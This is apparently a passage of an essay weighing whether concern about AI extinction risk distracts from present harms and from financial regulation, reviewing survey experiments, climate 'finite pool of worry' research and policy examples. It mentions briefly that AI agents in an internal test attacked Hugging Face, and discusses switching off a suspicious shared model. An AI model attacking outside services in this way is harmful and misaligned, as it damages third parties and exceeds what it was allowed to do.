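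The two aims could also conflict. People worried about AI want companies to switch off a suspicious model quickly, whereas people worried about banks want the service to keep running. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, notes that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms. The conflict is less severe if banks practise working without AI. For example, if 20 banks use one model and switching it off costs each of them £50 million a day, a one-day shutdown costs £1 billion. If a dangerous model would do £20 billion of damage, the shutdown is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above 5 per cent. If practice cuts the cost to £5 million per bank, that threshold falls to 0.5 per cent.

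The measure would still miss a lot. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a rule that covered only services sold to banks would not have required OpenAI to report them. Extending the rule to internal systems would do more to make AI safer, but it would be harder to justify as bank regulation, so the two groups would have to discuss whether they agree about AI.

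## Whether concern about AI draws attention from present harms

The case for putting finance first partly assumes that concern about AI displaces concern about finance, which is still untested. Most of the relevant research comes from a dispute within AI, between people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity and people who think this fear distracts from what AI is already doing. The second group points to harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination, all cited in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

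The dispute became heated in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and company heads signed it.

### Three complaints in one

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They thought a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and believed most signatories expected runaway AI to need an unforeseeable scientific advance. They argued that any company head who thought it was closer should shut down the data centres at once. They also distrusted people who wanted to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters", and feared that rules against future rogue AI would entrench the companies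 proposing them.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how concern about extinction might draw attention from present harms. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, academics can study only a limited number of dangers, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Rules aimed at superintelligence may also interfere with other aims. For instance, a ban on publishing the inner workings of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would make it harder to inspect models or compete with the largest companies. Attention to present harms, by contrast, does not weaken work on extinction risk, they think.

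*Nature* was harsher in an editorial that year. According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the editorial compared talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation.

These writers combine three claims. The first is that people who fear extinction will worry less about everything else. The second is that money and political time are limited, so work on distant dangers leaves less of both for present harms. The third is that companies talk about the future to escape rules on what they do now. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might worry equally about two dangers while their parliament had time for only one bill.

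The point about urgency is weaker now, because it relied on the assumption that runaway AI was a long way off, and Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction covers only the next decade. The three claims about distraction don't depend on that assumption.

### When one concern crowds out another

A donor who gives $100 to a theatre cannot give the same $100 to a hospital, so it makes sense to tell her that the hospital needs it more. It is less clear that concern about AI takes attention from present harms in the same way. People don't usually tell a neighbour to stop worrying about burglars because house fires are more common, and a neighbour shopping for a burglar alarm may well buy a smoke alarm too.

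Attention to AI reduces attention to banking only if both draw on the same limited resources, those resources are fully used, and the extra effort on AI comes out of banking rather than something else. AI and banking mostly have separate regulators and budgets. A bank examiner doesn't stop examining banks because another department hires people to test AI models. The separation is weaker than it was because central banks now study AI too, but much of that work concerns debt, which they ordinarily study.

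AI and banking compete for time in legislatures and space in newspapers. A parliament can't spend the same hour on an AI bill and a banking bill, but how much time banking loses depends on what else the AI bill displaces. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories a week, including 6 about banks and 2 about AI catastrophes, and the editor doubles the AI stories to 4. If the extra two replace non-AI stories at random across the paper, it runs about one fewer bank story every eight weeks. If they replace non-AI stories at random within a 20-story business section that contains all the bank and AI stories, it runs about two fewer every three weeks.

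### Experiments on worry

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the first claim. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five headlines and their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

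Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

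| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First experiment to use it | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is capable of | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of these six numbers are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. Only the first is statistically reliable after adjustment for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The one negative number, the fall in perceived impact in May, had an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The repeat in June found no such fall. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of up to 0.2 points is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

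People in every group thought AI was more likely to do immediate harm than to cause a catastrophe. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people complacent about AI's present harms. It is much weaker evidence about priorities, because participants could give every danger a ten, while voters and ministers have to choose among them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for years, and the experiments did not look at how foundations divide their grants or what lobbyists tell legislators. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

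The result is also hard to extend to banks. Reading that AI might kill everyone could easily make someone more suspicious of AI in general, including the program that screens job applications, but it gives them no reason to think about mortgage lending. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the importance of other social issues, which is closer to the question about finance, but their article concentrates on the ratings of AI.

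### The finite pool of worry

Research on climate change is more useful because it compares unrelated dangers. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so their concern about the environment falls when they worry more about something else. The pandemic was a severe test of this idea.

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) compares surveys of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the score fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose Covid-19. A third of the people in the original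 survey did not answer the second one, and wildfires and climate protests between the two surveys may have offset some of the pandemic's effect. Even so, if the most disruptive event in decades barely reduced worry about the climate, articles about superintelligence are unlikely to have done much to reduce worry about banks.

Attention to climate change, by contrast, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent in the months after it began. Tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5 per cent of the total, so if they had displaced other subjects evenly, the share containing "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.143 per cent. The much larger drop suggests that serious public issues compete mainly with one another,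 though lockdowns may also have left people with fewer climate events to tweet about.

Other studies have mixed results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research that found a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. It also describes a study of several countries by Sisco and colleagues, who concluded that attention is finite but worry may not be. In another experiment it cites, mentioning Covid-19 or Russia's military aggression made Europeans less willing to support climate policies than a message about the climate alone did. This experiment, which found some crowding out, is closer to a contest between AI and finance than a comparison of two sets of AI headlines is.

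The claim that concern about AI makes people worry less about present harms is probably wrong, but it is plausible that it draws their attention away from those harms. People may still believe that banks are dangerous while reading, posting and asking politicians about AI instead. This matters because legislators are more likely to respond to what voters ask about than to what they say they fear in surveys.

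### Laws, money and political time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the distraction argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk has four effects: it brings more hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Second, if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The paper examines whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

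They found little support for the first step. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in most policy debates about their industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually downplayed the dangers. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as larger dangers.

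The second step is doubtful too, because a law can serve both purposes. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may be a good use of money for someone worried about discrimination, but close to useless for someone worried about an AI takeover. They still conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, citing steady or growing public interest in AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, so they are not neutral, but critics can check their examples.

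The Californian example is weaker evidence than it seems. The governor vetoed the bill, so it can't show how passing a law on catastrophic risk affects other rules. The bill may even have taken up time that legislators would have spent on something else. It is also easier to cover everything in an executive order, because a president doesn't need legislative time to issue one.

These examples all date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show whether the laws of 2025 and 2026 followed the same pattern. Counting laws would not be enough to show whether concern about catastrophic risk drew attention from present harms, because a legislature that passed one law on catastrophic risk and three on present harms might otherwise have passed four on present harms. A better test would compare what happened to other bills, including those on banking, in similar legislatures that did and did not take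 up catastrophic risk.

In 2025, after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, Arvind Narayanan, who had co-written the reply to the extinction statement, announced that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him distinguishing individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from the coalitions that influence policy. He thought the fear had proved unfounded for the coalitions as well. Since the executive order of 2023, he wrote, the people working on AI safety and those working on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together. His knowledge of the subject and his admission of a mistake make him more believable, but this is still one person's impression of American politics.

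Concern about AI and concern about present harms may overlap even more in finance. When central banks warned about AI, they gained another reason to examine the financial system. A parliamentary inquiry into rogue superintelligence would not have the same effect, and could go on for months without discussing banks.

### Whether companies gain from the distraction

Chiang doubted in 2017 that technology companies warned about AI to divert attention from themselves. Swoboda and colleagues think such a strategy would be risky, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation. They also describe a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to focus on the dangers of its products would be unlikely to do that.

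But a company could ask for rules on future systems because they would cost it little today, or because only a rich company could afford to comply with them. Lazar and colleagues suspected the second motive. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a self-serving warning can still be true, so the best way to check the suspicion is to see who would have to pay for each proposed rule.

People in the industry also benefit from the opposite argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, argued that AI's current problems deserved full attention and doubted futuristic predictions, and a vice-president at Google co-wrote the Noema essay. If a company's interests discredit its warnings about extinction, they should equally discredit its reassurances. Even if AI companies do use distant dangers to avoid present rules, those rules are mostly about AI. None of these critics accuses banks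 of using fear of superintelligence to escape supervision, so this claim does not support putting finance first.

### The reverse charge

Some people who worry about extinction think their own concern is the one losing attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* agrees that most concerns about AI don't compete, but says that arguments over AI ethics have made "safety" an unwelcome word in Washington, so officials who would listen to a warning about extinction dismiss it before anyone can explain it. One reader of the post added that people who treat a present harm as the real problem can draw money and researchers away from the larger one, and may be satisfied with an AI that merely avoids the fault they noticed. The reader thought the damage ran only in that direction, whereas Richards and colleagues claimed the opposite, and neither side offers measurements.

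Price, a philosopher, argues that the two mistakes are not equally bad. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. AI might kill eight billion people, so Price thinks anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs a very strong case, and that Nature did not have one.

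This is a good answer to anyone who wants people to stop discussing extinction, but it doesn't establish how much attention the subject should get. A danger can deserve study by a few hundred researchers but not most of a parliament's time. Price favours studying near and distant risks together and regards the quarrel between the two camps as the real distraction.

People concerned about extinction and people concerned about present harms may also need each other. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents, and the results supported the view that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure.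 If that view is right, even someone who cares only about extinction has a practical reason to talk about unemployment.

A financial crisis could be a more serious competitor for public attention. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite British and American studies in which the recession after 2008 seemed to lower concern about climate change. The pandemic did not have that effect in Britain, perhaps because people had worried about the climate long enough by 2020 for the concern to become settled. Concern about advanced AI is much newer, so it may be as easy to displace as concern about the climate was in 2008. A banking crisis might draw attention away from AI just when AI companies were running out of money and deciding whether to keep their safety staff.
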